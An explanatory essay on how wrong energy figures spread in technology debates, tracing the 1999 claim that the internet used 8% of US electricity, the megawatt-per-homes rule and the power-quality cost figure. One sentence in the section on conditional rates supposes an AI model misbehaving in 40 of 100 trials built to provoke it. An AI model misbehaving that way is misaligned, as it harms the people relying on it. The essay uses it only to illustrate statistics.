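# How Wrong Numbers Spread in Debates About New Technology: Internet Energy, Video Streaming and AI

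## What is a headline number made of, and how can it go wrong?

Since the late 1990s, analysts, campaigners and journalists have published large figures for the electricity used by new technologies, first the internet, then video streaming, and now artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the best-known figures were badly wrong. Two examples are the 1999 claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity and the claim, about twenty years later, that watching half an hour of Netflix caused the same emissions as driving almost four miles.

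A *headline number* is a single figure that circulates without its method or caveats. Its *provenance* is the chain of sources from the quoted figure back to the first calculation or measurement. In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) traced four widely quoted energy figures to their sources and judged all four misleading or wrong. In their view, misreadings most often begin with imprecise terms and boundaries, and with electricity the imprecision usually starts with the units.

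### Power, energy and data

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period of time. Power is measured in watts. A thousand watts make a kilowatt (kW), a million a megawatt (MW) and a billion a gigawatt (GW). Multiplying watts by hours gives energy in watt-hours. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that is on for five hours and uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

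National totals need a bigger unit, the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. American data centres used 183 billion kWh, or 183 TWh, in 2024, according to Gigafact's *Can a single data center use as much power as 5,000 homes?* (2025). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about 21 GW. A writer who reports that a data centre "uses 100 megawatts a year" has confused power with energy, and the reader cannot tell which one was meant.

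Confusing bits with bytes makes a data figure wrong by a factor of eight. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. Internet providers sell speed in megabits per second, while most people think of files in megabytes or gigabytes. A video stream of 5 megabits per second delivers 18,000 megabits in an hour. Dividing by eight gives 2,250 megabytes, or 2.25 gigabytes (GB). Someone who forgets to divide gets 18 GB. The streaming estimate included this kind of error.

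*Energy intensity* links the two sets of units by giving the energy used per unit of service, such as kilowatt-hours per gigabyte or per viewing hour. If a network uses 0.1 kWh to carry a gigabyte (a round number for illustration), the hour of video above uses 0.225 kWh, slightly more than the light bulb did.

Published intensities vary much more than one would expect of a physical quantity. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than 100 studies, describes two early estimates for the internet: 136 kWh per gigabyte, published in 2004 by Koomey and others, and 0.0064 kWh per gigabyte, published in 2011. By the first estimate, the hour of video uses 306 kWh, as much as an average American household uses in ten days. By the second, it uses about as much as the bulb does in twenty minutes.

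### Three factors, each twice too large

Nobody meters all the computers in a country, so analysts often estimate their total electricity use by multiplying the number of computers by the use of each. This is a *bottom-up estimate*. Suppose a country has 100 million computers, each drawing 100 watts for 2,000 hours a year. Together they use 20 TWh a year. If an analyst assumes 200 million computers, each drawing 200 watts for 4,000 hours, the estimate is 160 TWh. None of these inputs looks absurd, but the estimate is eight times too large because the three doublings multiply (2 × 2 × 2). Even three overestimates of 30% more than double the result.

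Errors can also cancel. If an estimate assumes twice as many machines as there are, each using half its true power, the total will still be right, so a plausible total is only weak evidence that the inputs are right.

You can catch many of these mistakes with a *cross-check against a known total*, which means scaling the estimate up and comparing it with an independently measured total. EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* lists 143 million residential customers in the United States, who used an average of 863 kWh a month, or roughly 1,480 TWh a year altogether. Even if each line looks careful, a count of American home appliances that adds up to 2,000 TWh a year contains a mistake.

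### One megawatt, 1,000 homes

"One megawatt powers 1,000 homes" is probably the most familiar headline number in energy reporting. A megawatt is 1,000 kW, so the rule allots 1 kW to each home. It dates from the 1970s. California's grid operator gave it to reporters during the state's power crisis of 2000–2001, and later switched to 750 homes per megawatt on the advice of the utilities.

Koomey and colleagues tested the rule of 1,000 homes per megawatt against California data for 1999. A megawatt served about 1,200 homes on average over the year, but only about 600 at peak demand, when the average household drew about 1.6 kW. The rule is therefore roughly right for annual consumption, but a planner who used it to size the supply for a new suburb would come up 40% short on the hottest afternoon of the summer.

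Household demand varies even more than those statewide averages do. A typical detached house might draw 3 to 5 kW at peak, and a flat less than 1 kW. In Sacramento, where hot summers lead to heavy use of air conditioning, peak demand averaged more than 3 kW per household, so a megawatt would serve at most 330 homes.

The power plant varies too. Its rated capacity is the most it can produce, and its *capacity factor* is its average output as a share of that maximum. A 100 MW wind farm with a capacity factor of 30% averages 30 MW. An older official formula, in *Number of Home Electricity Needs Met Calculation*, puts the pieces together:

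homes = rated capacity × capacity factor × 8,760 hours ÷ yearly use per home

With the capacity factors from that calculation (36% for wind, 22.5% for solar panels) and EIA's household figures for 2024, one megawatt of rated capacity corresponds to roughly this many homes:

| Homes in | Plant at full output all year | Wind | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,450 | 520 | 330 |
| United States, average | 850 | 300 | 190 |
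| Louisiana | 610 | 220 | 140 |

So the same megawatt can be said to power anywhere from 140 to 1,450 homes, even before accounting for peak demand. Reporters have nonetheless applied the 1,000-home rule indiscriminately. Koomey and colleagues cite a *USA Today* story that used it for an Irish wind project when grid operators were assuming about 350 homes per megawatt for wind. In 2003 Reuters described 4,497 MW of Texas power stations as enough for 4.5 million average homes. In UtiliPoint's *What is a Megawatt?* (2003), an analyst checked that claim. Texan households used about 14,000 kWh a year each, so 4.5 million of them needed 63 million megawatt-hours. Running nonstop, the stations could produce 39.4 million at most, so they would have had to run at 160% of capacity to meet that demand.

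UtiliPoint calls the rule a myth, while Koomey and colleagues accept it as an approximation for many purposes. Their view seems fairer, because the American average today is about 850 homes, which is close enough to give a sense of scale. The figure becomes unreliable when someone applies it to a particular place or plant.

A small change in wording can make a headline number wrong. South Fork Wind, a 132 MW wind farm, supplies Long Island. Its developer, Orsted, said that it powers 70,000 homes. For The New Bedford Light's *How many homes does an offshore wind farm actually power?* (2025), a reporter divided the energy the farm had sold in a year by the average Long Island household's use and got 53,000. The Long Island Power Authority then confirmed both numbers. Households across New York State use less electricity than households on Long Island, so 70,000 is right for "New York homes"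 but a third too high for "Long Island homes". Orsted's website had used both phrases. The authority had also told a newspaper that a megawatt is enough for about 400 homes, which would make 28,000 at the farm's average output of 70 MW.

Campaigners now use the rule in the other direction, to convey the size of data centres. Clean Wisconsin's *Data Center Power Need Comparison* (2025) equates the combined 3.9 GW demand of two Wisconsin projects with that of 4.3 million homes, at 0.9 kW each. The comparison is striking because the state has only 2.8 million residential customers. The division is correct, but it assumes that the projects draw 3.9 GW in every hour of the year. If they averaged 70% of that, the figure would fall to 3 million homes. Cook's *How much is a gigawatt?* gives 800,000 homes per gigawatt, compared with Clean Wisconsin's 1.1 million, because it uses an average American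 home, at 1.2 kW, rather than a Wisconsin one.

### The faults

The same few faults turn up again and again in numbers of this kind, and they need names.

A *unit error* comes from confusing or misconverting units, such as bits and bytes, megawatts and megawatt-hours, or litres and cubic metres. It is the easiest fault to prove, because the result is often off by a recognisable factor, such as eight or a thousand.

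The *system boundary* is the choice of what to count in a figure. Coroamă and Hilty (2014), in *Assessing internet energy intensity*, attribute the 20,000-fold spread in estimates of the internet's energy use per gigabyte mainly to the year studied and whether the analyst counted users' devices. Including laptops and televisions gives a far higher figure than counting only the network. Coroamă and Hilty argue for leaving devices out. Either choice is defensible, but figures that include devices can't fairly be compared with figures that exclude them.

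The year matters because *outdated inputs* can ruin an estimate. Kamiya and Coroamă attribute a factor of ten in that spread to efficiency gains over the seven years between the two estimates, which means that energy intensity halved roughly every two years. At that pace, anyone who multiplies this year's traffic by an intensity from five years ago would overstate the energy about fivefold. A five-year-old figure for household electricity use would do little harm, because household use changes slowly.

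South Fork's 70,000 Long Island homes are an example of an *average mistaken for a particular case*. Energy intensity can be misread in the same way, though less obviously. UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* quotes the energy researcher Eric Masanet, who explains that 20% more data does not mean 20% more energy because networks use much of their electricity whether or not anyone is sending anything. He compares them to a train, which needs nearly as much energy half full as full. Dividing the train's energy by its passengers gives a true average, but a poor estimate of the energy one more passenger adds.

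A *conditional rate* is how often something is observed under specified test conditions, and it may not hold under others. If an AI model misbehaves in 40 of 100 trials designed to provoke misbehaviour, that does not mean it misbehaves in 40% of ordinary conversations. Oil geologists have long had terms for a similar distinction, which Koomey and colleagues explain. A "conditional" estimate assumes that a region holds oil worth extracting and gives only the amount. A "fully risked" estimate multiplies that amount by the chance that the oil is there, so ten billion barrels with a 40% chance of existing count as four billion.

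A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, while a forecast is what its author expects to happen. Journalists often report a scenario as a forecast, and they usually choose the most dramatic one. Kamiya and Coroamă found that the media had widely cited worst-case projections for 2030 or 2040 from the data-centre studies they rated lowest. The same thing had happened in the debate over drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Nearly everyone in that debate used the US Geological Survey's 1998 estimates, which gave a 5% chance that existing technology could recover 16 billion barrels from the whole region, regardless of cost. The average estimate for the area in dispute was 3.2 billion barrels at $20 a barrel and zero at $15. Koomey and colleagues collected 35 news stories on the subject, and 24 of them printed the 16 billion figure.

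Supporters of drilling had good reason to like that figure, and opponents preferred the 3.2 billion. This is *motivated reuse*, which means repeating a figure because it supports one's aims, with less scrutiny than an unwelcome figure would get. It does not require anyone to lie, since both numbers were in the survey's results.

The last fault is *lost provenance*, and the best example in Koomey and colleagues concerns the cost of poor-quality power, the small voltage spikes and dips that disrupt machinery. In 1989 Jane Clemmensen, a research engineer who later co-wrote *Sorry, Wrong Number* as Jane Thornton, gave a rough illustration at a conference. A quality expert had said that American manufacturers spent up to 25 cents of every sales dollar on quality problems of all kinds. She supposed that 1.5 to 3 of those cents were due to power quality. Manufacturing sales were $853.6 billion in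 1987, so the cost came to between $12.8 billion and $25.6 billion. She acknowledged that the calculation was simple and noted that a true economic study would work industry by industry.

*Business Week* printed $26 billion in 1991, and *The Wall Street Journal* printed $12 billion the year after. Neither gave the range, explained how the figure was derived, or mentioned that it covered only manufacturing. Other analysts then quoted $25 billion as the cost of all reliability problems, including blackouts, to the entire US economy. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, started from the same basis and estimated $50 billion, partly to allow for inflation. In a *citation cascade* like this one, people repeat a figure because others have, so many citations rest on one source. By June 2000, analysts at Banc of America Securities had told investors, with no further calculation,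 that the $50 billion could grow to more than $100 billion.

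## Why was the claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity wrong?

The 8% figure came from adding up eight estimates, all of which were too high. Mark Mills, an American energy and technology consultant, published it in *The Internet Begins with Coal*, a May 1999 report for the Greening Earth Society, a group founded by an association of utilities and coal companies. On 31 May, he and *Forbes* columnist Peter Huber summarised the report in the magazine.

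Huber and Mills wrote that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity. Including the electricity used to build and run computers that were not on the network raised their estimate to 13%. They also thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

That summer Mills argued over these numbers by email with Amory Lovins, co-head of Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) contains the article and their messages. The most detailed check came in December from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Jonathan Koomey's group had studied the electricity use of office equipment for years. At the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, checked Mills's estimate line by line and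 replaced his inputs with measurements where they had them.

| Line | Units (millions) | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley Lab (TWh a year) | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of major internet companies | 0.033 | 72 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Web sites | 4 (Berkeley Lab: 0.8) | 52 | 2.1 | 25 |
| Telephone exchanges | 0.01 | 43 | 4.8 | 9 |
| PCs in offices | 40 | 44 | 7.2 | 6 |
| PCs at home | 41 | 31 | 5.0 | 6 |
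| Routers on the internet | 2 | 16 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Routers on local and private networks | 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Manufacture of equipment | 19.5 | 29 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Total | | 295 | 36 | 8 |

### Mainframes and web servers

The largest item in Mills's estimate was mainframes, the big central computers that ran major commercial web sites. He assumed there were 33,000 of them, each using 250 kW around the clock, half for the machine and half for cooling. His count relied on an industry handbook that classed any computer costing more than $350,000 as a mainframe. But the 125 kW he assigned to each machine was about as much as Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer drew, and that computer cost tens of millions of dollars and was one of the most powerful in the world.

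Koomey and colleagues started instead from an IBM model that Mills had cited as an example of the latest mainframes. Its rated power, the most its power supply can draw, was 6.4 kW. Electronic equipment typically draws a third to a half of its rating, so they took 3.2 kW and multiplied it by four to allow for peripheral equipment. They then added 50% for cooling, which is an upper limit because an ordinary chiller removes at least two units of heat for each unit of electricity. The result was 19.2 kW per mainframe. This correction alone cut Mills's total by 66.5 TWh, more than a fifth.

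Mills's largest proportional error was in his estimate for web sites, which was 25 times too high because he counted five times too many servers and assumed each used five times too much power. He had read that the web hosted five million sites, took 70% of them as American, and rounded the result up from 3.5 to 4 million. He then treated each site as a separate computer drawing 1.5 kW, although he acknowledged elsewhere in his report that one server can host dozens of sites. The rounding alone added 6.6 TWh, three times the corrected total for web sites. Koomey and colleagues assumed five sites per server, which left 800,000 servers, and cut the power of each to 0.3 kW. Mills had included half a kilowatt per server for peripherals, "especially data backup", although backup equipment runs once a day and serves many machines.

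### The 1,000-watt PC

Mills put a typical PC and its peripherals at 1,000 W. The Berkeley group found that a recent PC averaged about 40 W over a day and that a 17-inch monitor used about 90 W. Twenty people in their office shared a printer that drew 163 W while printing, or about 8 W each even if it printed constantly. These add up to less than 140 W, but the group allowed 200 W. They also reduced the typical time online from 12 hours a week to seven, since other surveys had found only about two. These changes cut the two PC entries in the estimate from 75 TWh to about 12 TWh.

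Huber and Mills also made a multiplication error. A 1,000 W machine that runs for 12 hours a week uses 624 kWh a year, but in *Forbes* they put the figure at about 1,000 kWh. Mills put it at about 600 kWh in his emails.

In *The Computer and the Dynamo* (*American Scientist*, 2001), Brian Hayes looked for the origin of Mills's figure of 1,000 watts. One of Mills's footnotes cited an online tool from a maker of backup power supplies. The tool gave 205 watts for the equipment Mills described. The other four-fifths of the 1,000 watts represented unspecified devices elsewhere on the network.

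Hayes then tested the computers in his own home. The labels on the equipment added up to 2,400 W, which could not be right, because his electricity bills showed the whole house averaged 868 W. He borrowed a meter and found that a computer labelled 400 W drew about 50 W in active use. All his equipment together usually drew 150 to 170 W while he worked. He warned against extrapolating from one home office to the country, but his readings agree with the Berkeley group's and are far below 1,000 W.

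### The smaller lines

Mills assumed that each telephone exchange used 500 kW, when most used 30 to 50 kW. Koomey and colleagues had no national breakdown of exchanges by size, so they multiplied total call minutes by a phone company's figure for energy per minute. This gave 12 TWh for all exchanges, and they assigned 40% of it to the internet to match Mills's method. The result is equivalent to about 55 kW per exchange, reasonably close to the direct figures of 30 to 50 kW.

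Mills assumed that routers, which direct traffic between networks, drew about 1 kW each. He wrote that he had used half a kilowatt for the smaller ones, but his total implies that he didn't. An engineer at Cisco, the largest router manufacturer, told Lovins that only its top models drew 1.5 to 2 kW and that it had sold perhaps several thousand of them. Cisco had made more than a million of its best-selling type, which was rated at 40 W.

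Mills assumed that manufacturing a PC used 1,500 kWh of electricity. The Japanese manufacturer NEC had estimated that making one emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 128 kg of carbon dioxide. If all those emissions came from Japanese power stations, manufacturing a PC would use about 300 kWh, so the Berkeley group used 300 kWh as an upper bound.

Most of the overestimate came from the energy Mills assigned to each device. Correcting only the energy per device, while keeping his number of servers and hours of use, lowers the total from 295 TWh to about 47 TWh.

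### How Mills defended the estimate

Mills answered his critics before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in February 2000. Koomey (2000) reprinted the full testimony, with replies between the paragraphs, in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*.

Mills said that he had never attempted an inventory and had instead used "sequential approximation", which he compared to estimating the crowd in a stadium by counting hot dogs and soft drinks. He said the answer only had to be roughly right. Koomey replied that a rough estimate is accurate only if its assumptions are accurate. The errors did not cancel out, because every line of Mills's estimate was too high, by factors of 3 to 25.

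Mills's main defence of the 1,000 watts was that it covered equipment "behind the wall", meaning the network hardware a connected PC depends on. Such equipment exists, but Mills never listed it. The Berkeley group checked its own network and found that it added tens of watts per PC, not 800. Lovins pointed out that routers and servers already had their own lines in the table, so Mills might be counting them twice. Hayes noticed that the device counts were also inconsistent. Huber and Mills had written that two or three pieces of network equipment lay behind every piece on a desk. With 100 million connected PCs, that would mean 200 to 300 million devices behind the wall, but Mills's table had only 7 million routers and web servers.

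Mills also argued that the relevant measure was electricity used over a year, not watts. He said he had assumed 750 kWh per PC, in line with other studies, including a 1995 study by Koomey's own group that gave 650 kWh for a PC and printer. Koomey answered that the 650 kWh covered all of an office computer's use and included a whole laser printer, which 10 to 20 people would normally share. Counting only one person's share of the printer lowered the figure to about 425 kWh. Mills was supposed to be counting only time on the internet, which he had put at 12 hours a week, or roughly a third of office hours. A third of 425 kWh is about 140 kWh, less than a fifth of the 750 kWh he used.

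He had made a similar argument about hours in his report. Many people leave their PCs on for 50 hours a week, he wrote, so 1,000 W for 12 hours gives about the same energy as a realistic 200 to 300 W for 50. The arithmetic is right, but electricity used to write letters or do accounts in the other 38 hours does not belong in a total for the internet.

Mills told Congress that he had since found "hard data" from Netcraft, an internet survey firm, confirming the figure of four million servers. Koomey found that Netcraft counted each domain name as a separate server, even where one computer ran many of them, so its survey repeated the original mistake. At one internet provider that Koomey's group visited, each machine hosted hundreds of sites. The group had also measured a large four-processor server at about 270 W and smaller, more typical ones at 50 to 100 W.

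Mills also complained repeatedly in his emails with Lovins that nobody had offered a rival total. After Lovins sent him twenty numbered comments and queries, Mills replied that a discussion could progress only when both sides had put forward a complete national figure. Lovins answered that the burden of proof lay with whoever made the claim, and that critics could refute an estimate without producing a better one. He was right, because a calculation that treats web sites as computers is wrong whether or not anyone knows how many computers there are. Still, Mills's question about how much electricity all this equipment used was fair, and in 2000 the Berkeley group set out to answer it.

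### How good was the correction?

Koomey and colleagues called their memo preliminary, and several of its inputs were guesses. They had no data to support the figure of five sites per server, though they thought it was too low. Their figure of seven hours a week online was the midpoint between surveys that disagreed widely. Their estimate of the energy used per call minute came from one contact at a phone company. They accepted Mills's assumption that a tenth of other companies' mainframes did nothing but serve web sites, because they couldn't test it. They also kept his router counts, although he had twice as many large routers as small ones and one would expect a network to have more small ones.

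Using values that favored Mills for the uncertain assumptions would raise the memo's total from 36 TWh to about 55 TWh, still less than a fifth of Mills's 295 TWh. This calculation uses a Swiss study's average of 30 kW per mainframe, plus 50% for cooling, and assumes one site per server and 12 hours a week for the typical PC. Other assumptions in the memo were already deliberately generous to Mills. When Koomey rechecked the office PCs with better data in 2000, he concluded that the memo's 7.2 TWh should have been about 4 TWh.

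A deeper problem was deciding which electricity use to attribute to the internet. A household may buy a PC for writing, games and accounts as well as the internet, and there is no correct way to divide its electricity use among them. The internet may also replace other uses of electricity, such as fax machines and television. Koomey and colleagues concluded that Mills had asked the wrong question, and that analysts should count the electricity used by all computing equipment, whatever people use it for.

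US electricity consumption was about 3,300 TWh, so 36 TWh was roughly 1% of the total. Mills asked whether he could quote the laboratory as saying that the internet used 1% of the nation's electricity. Koomey refused, and said Mills could quote him only as believing that the 8% estimate was too high by a factor of eight. He later explained that an absolute figure would have implied more precision than such a shaky calculation could support.

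### From 8% to 13%

Mills had less support for extending his estimate from the internet to all computing. In their 2002 review, Koomey and colleagues wrote that he added 5% to his 8% because he had misunderstood an article they published in 1996. They did not explain the misunderstanding, but the addition is suspiciously large. Five per cent of US electricity was about 165 TWh, while the 1995 study on which the article was based estimated that all commercial-sector computers and printers used about 50 TWh in 1993.

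The emails show how Mills also misread a government survey, which he used to check his estimate. He believed that the 43 million PCs in commercial buildings had used 98 TWh in 1995, and argued that with so many more machines since then, 300 TWh for the internet could not be far off. Lovins divided 98 TWh by 43 million and got 2,279 kWh per PC, which would require each machine to draw 260 W day and night, or about 910 W during office hours. That seemed implausible, so he read the survey's notes, which showed that the 98 TWh covered all office equipment, including mainframes, printers, copiers, typewriters and cash registers, and that the 43 million included simple terminals as well as PCs.

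By coincidence, the survey also contained a figure of 13%, which was office equipment's share of the electricity used in commercial buildings. The 98 TWh was only about 3% of all US electricity.

By June 2000 the Berkeley group had completed the full count they had recommended. Office equipment in homes, businesses and factories used 71 TWh, and network equipment used another 3 TWh. Koomey added 12 TWh for telephone exchanges, which made 86 TWh, or 2.6% of national consumption. Manufacturing could add at most 21 TWh, which would bring the total for the digital economy to 3.2%, a quarter of what Mills had claimed.

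Others reached similar results. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little put commercial office equipment at about 3% in January 2002, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Information Technology and Resource Use*. Federal statistics put PCs at only 1.6%, but American Scientist pointed out that this figure left out home printers and some internet equipment. The printers were counted under "electronics", a category that also included some audio and video equipment and made up 10% of household use. Even if everything in that category had been computer equipment, the share would have risen only to about 5%.

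### The missing growth

If the internet had grown to use 8% of the nation's electricity within a few years, the increase should have been visible in the national totals. But the head of the EIA told the same House hearing that growth in electricity sales had slowed, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year since. The economy had meanwhile grown faster than before.

Joseph Romm, a former energy official, had applied a narrower version of this test in July 1999. He found that the growth in electricity use that Mills claimed for the internet was larger than the entire increase in electricity sales to buildings from 1996 to 1998. If Mills was right, all other electricity use in buildings combined must have fallen during an economic boom and, in 1998, a record hot summer.

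National totals cannot show how much electricity the internet used, since other demand might have slowed for unrelated reasons. Koomey thought the totals alone could not settle the matter without several more years of data. But given the slowdown, Mills needed to explain which other uses had fallen, and he didn't.

### Half the grid by 2010

The forecast is the weakest of the three numbers. In his report, Mills expected computing to use 30 to 50% of US electricity within two decades. The version in *Forbes* gave only the 50% figure and said computing would reach it within one decade.

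To test Mills's forecast that computing would use 50% of US electricity in 2010, Koomey and colleagues calculated what it implied for all other electricity use. They accepted his figure of 13% for 1999 and took total demand from the government's official projection. Computing's electricity use would have to grow by almost 15% a year, to four and a half times its 1999 level. All other use would have to fall by about a third, although the projection assumed 12% more households and 32% more industrial output.

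Mills expected total demand to grow by 3 to 4% a year, faster than the government did, so the researchers repeated the test at 3.5%. If total use in 1999 was 100 units, with 13 going to computing and 87 to everything else, it would reach 146 units after 11 years. For computing to use half of that, other uses would still have to fall from 87 units to 73. Computing would also have to add 180 TWh every year, about as much as all American data centres used in 2024.

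For other uses to stay at 87 units while making up half the total, total demand would have to grow by 74% in 11 years, to 174 units. That is about 5% a year, more than twice the rate since 1995.

Mills did not argue that computers would save a great deal of electricity elsewhere, an argument one could use to defend the forecast. In *Forbes*, he and Huber had argued nearly the opposite. They accepted that the internet might cut demand for petrol, diesel and heating fuel, but not for electricity.

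The case for rapid growth was that spending on computers was soaring and electricity use would follow. Koomey objected that companies were spending more on mainframes than ten years earlier, yet each machine used less than half as much power. The manager of a large Californian telephone exchange had also told him that its data traffic was doubling or quadrupling every year, while the building's electricity use had not grown in five years. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that electricity use need not rise with traffic. At the end of 2002 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published scenarios for 2020. According to a summary by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, RAND's researchers judged a 50% share of electricity use completely implausible, and office and communications equipment stayed below 5% in all their scenarios.

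## How did the claim spread after it had been refuted?

Berkeley Lab finished its memo in December 1999, and most of the documented repetitions of the claim came later. Koomey and colleagues found six news stories, three magazine editorials and five investment-bank reports that used the *Forbes* numbers with little or no indication that they were disputed. They also listed an article in the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). They counted only the items they came across, so the true number is probably higher.

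| Date | Publication | Share of US electricity | Supposed user | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Deutsche Bank | 13% | Internet and related equipment | Mills |
| June 2000 | *San Francisco Chronicle* | 13% | Computers and peripherals | Nobody |
| June 2000 | *USA Today* | 13% | Computers | EPRI |
| June 2000 | Banc of America | 8–13% | "Internet-related demand" | Huber and Mills |
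| August 2000 | *USA Today* | 13% | Computers and peripherals | Industry figures |
| August 2000 | *Business Week* | Up to 10% of commercial use | Fax machines, printers, PCs | "Estimates" |
| August 2000 | *Fortune* | 12–14% | "New-economy sectors" | Mills |
| August 2000 | *Energy Markets* | 8–13% | "Internet-related demand" | Banc of America, citing Huber and Mills |
| August 2000 | Stephens | 10% | Internet | Nobody |
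| September 2000 | JP Morgan | 16% of "the total energy pie" | Computing and telecoms | Nobody |
| September 2000 | Salomon Smith Barney | 13% | Internet and related equipment | Mills |
| Winter 2000 | EPRI's magazine | 13% | Information technology | Nobody |
| April 2001 | *Mechanical Engineering* | Nearly 10% | Internet alone | EIA |
| May 2001 | ZDNet News | 8–13% | Internet technology sector | EIA |
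| May 2002 | *Newsweek* | 15% | Making and running computers | Nobody |

The *Business Week* figure may not belong on the list, because "up to 10%" was a share of *commercial* electricity and may well have been right. The government survey that Mills misread had put office equipment at 13% of the electricity used in commercial buildings.

Most of the others had changed the figure. Huber and Mills had given 8% for the internet and 13% for all computing. Banc of America combined the two into a range and applied it to the internet. JP Morgan's 16% and *Newsweek*'s 15% match neither number.

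Several writers also claimed that electricity use by computers or the internet had grown explosively. The *Chronicle* wrote that computers' share of US electricity had risen from less than 1% in 1993, and Stephens wrote that the internet's share had risen from roughly zero. Salomon Smith Barney told investors that personal computers had used about 3% of US electricity in 1995, according to the Department of Energy, and that the internet and related equipment used 13% in 1999, according to Mills. The two figures came from different sources and covered different equipment, but together they looked like a fourfold rise in four years. A rise from 3% to 13% would have meant about 340 TWh of new demand, but total US consumption had grown by no more than about 300 TWh.

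### From a consultant to a federal agency

As the figure spread, its apparent source became more respectable. The figure came from a consultant's report for an industry-backed group. In June 2000 *USA Today* ran an Associated Press story that credited it to EPRI, which the story described as a research group that studies the utility industry. EPRI's own magazine printed the 13% figure in an issue dated Winter 2000, apparently some months later, so the reporter probably got the number from someone at the institute. EPRI's article didn't name Mills either, and attributed the forecast of 50% to "some industry observers".

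By the spring of 2001, *Mechanical Engineering* and ZDNet were attributing the figure to the EIA, whose head had told Congress that growth in electricity sales was slowing. It's unclear where the attribution came from. One guess is that someone confused the EIA's head with Mills, who had testified at the same hearing.

Readers who doubted Mills could have looked up his record, but they had little reason to check numbers that carried the EIA's name. Koomey and colleagues write that *Forbes* also lent the numbers credibility just by publishing them. At least two trade groups then put the numbers in press releases, and many reporters copied the releases word for word. California's power crisis also helped the claim spread, because people wanted to know where all the electricity was going.

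The forecast from *The Internet Begins with Coal* spread in the same way. In August 2000 Stephens wrote that, by "some estimates", the internet and its supporting equipment would use half of domestic power within ten years. The following June, the fund company Munder drew on Stephens when it wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* advertisement that computers alone were "expected to account for 50%" by 2010. The advertisement promoted Munder's fund of alternative-energy stocks and discussed wind turbines.

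On 5 October 2000, *USA Today* printed a correction to its August story, giving Berkeley Lab's figure of about 3% and noting that there was "much debate". ZDNet and *Newsweek* published their versions after the correction.

### The power-quality figure and EPRI's name

EPRI's name had already helped another number spread. In 1989, Jane Clemmensen gave an illustrative estimate that poor-quality power cost American manufacturers $12.8 billion to $25.6 billion. That estimate grew into a $50 billion cost for the whole economy. Clemmensen worked at SRI International, a research institute, and did contract work for EPRI, so people often attributed her estimate to EPRI.

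Clemmensen had also published a separate estimate of $13.3 billion for service businesses, based on other industry sources, but almost nobody repeated it. Newspapers, sales brochures and business plans usually cited the top of her manufacturing range.

The losses that the figure was said to cover changed along with the amount. Clemmensen had left out blackouts, but EPRI's $50 billion included them. Banc of America then described the $50 billion as the cost of "power quality breakdowns", which would exclude blackouts. In 2001 *The Washington Post* credited EPRI with an estimate of $15 billion to $30 billion for "power interruptions". A trade journal had printed the same range in 1998, without a source, for productivity lost to poor power quality. That range resembles Clemmensen's, but Koomey and colleagues could not establish whether it came from her.

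According to a later *New York Times* article, EPRI eventually separated the two problems and estimated that power failures cost $104 billion a year and poor power quality $15 billion. If that split is roughly right, Banc of America's figure for power quality was more than three times too high.

The bank used the $50 billion figure to recommend shares in companies that made protective equipment. It compared these American losses with the $12 billion the whole world spent on such equipment, and concluded that the losses were about five times the spending. The ratio is closer to four, and it means little because one number is national and the other global. In the same report, the bank told investors that the internet used 8 to 13% of the country's electricity, so its case for rising demand rested partly on two numbers whose original caveats were missing.

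### Ranges that nobody had estimated

About twenty other stories did mention a disagreement over the internet's electricity use. Some handled it well. *The New York Times Magazine* reported in July 2001 that the West Virginia Coal Association put the internet's share at 13% on its website, and added that the best studies suggested 3%. Most of the others gave the impression that experts disagreed.

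Reporters often tried to be fair by printing a range. The Associated Press reported that internet equipment used "from 1 percent to as high as 13 percent" of national demand. The low end was presumably Berkeley Lab's result for the internet, and the high end was Mills's figure for all computing. Berkeley Lab had estimated 1% for the internet and 3% for all computing, while Mills had estimated 8% and 13%. A reader who took the midpoint of the printed range would have arrived at 7%, close to the 8% claim that the laboratory had refuted.

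The *San Jose Mercury News* reported a range of 3 to 20% and wrote that some people expected 40% by 2010. Koomey and colleagues could not find the source of the 20% or 40% figure.

They measured the same effect in their 35 news stories about oil in the Arctic refuge. The high estimates in those stories averaged 13 billion barrels and the low ones 7.6 billion. A reader who took the midpoint would get about 10 billion, three times the Geological Survey's average estimate for the disputed area at $20 a barrel. Twenty-one of the stories named the Survey as the source, but few if any quoted anyone who worked there. Calling the Survey might have improved accuracy more than quoting another advocate.

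A range is useful when it gives estimated limits for one quantity, but these ranges combined different people's claims about different quantities.

### The iPhone and the refrigerator

The claim also came back as a smaller, more memorable comparison. On 7 September 2000, Huber and Mills wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the network behind a wireless Palm VII, an early handheld computer, used as much electricity as a refrigerator, or 1,000 to 2,000 kWh a year. A detailed check published by Koomey and others in 2004 found the figure about 2,000 times too high, which would make the true amount 1 kWh a year or less.

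Mills (2013) revived the comparison with a new device in *The Cloud Begins with Coal*, an August 2013 report sponsored by two coal and mining associations. He wrote that watching an hour of video a week on a phone or tablet used more electricity "in the remote networks" each year than two new refrigerators. In an endnote, he calculated that an hour of high-definition video was 2.8 GB, so a year's viewing came to about 146 GB. At 2 kWh per gigabyte, running the network took about 300 kWh. He added the same again for manufacturing the network equipment and 100 kWh for manufacturing the tablet. The total was 700 kWh, twice the 350 kWh he allowed for a refrigerator.

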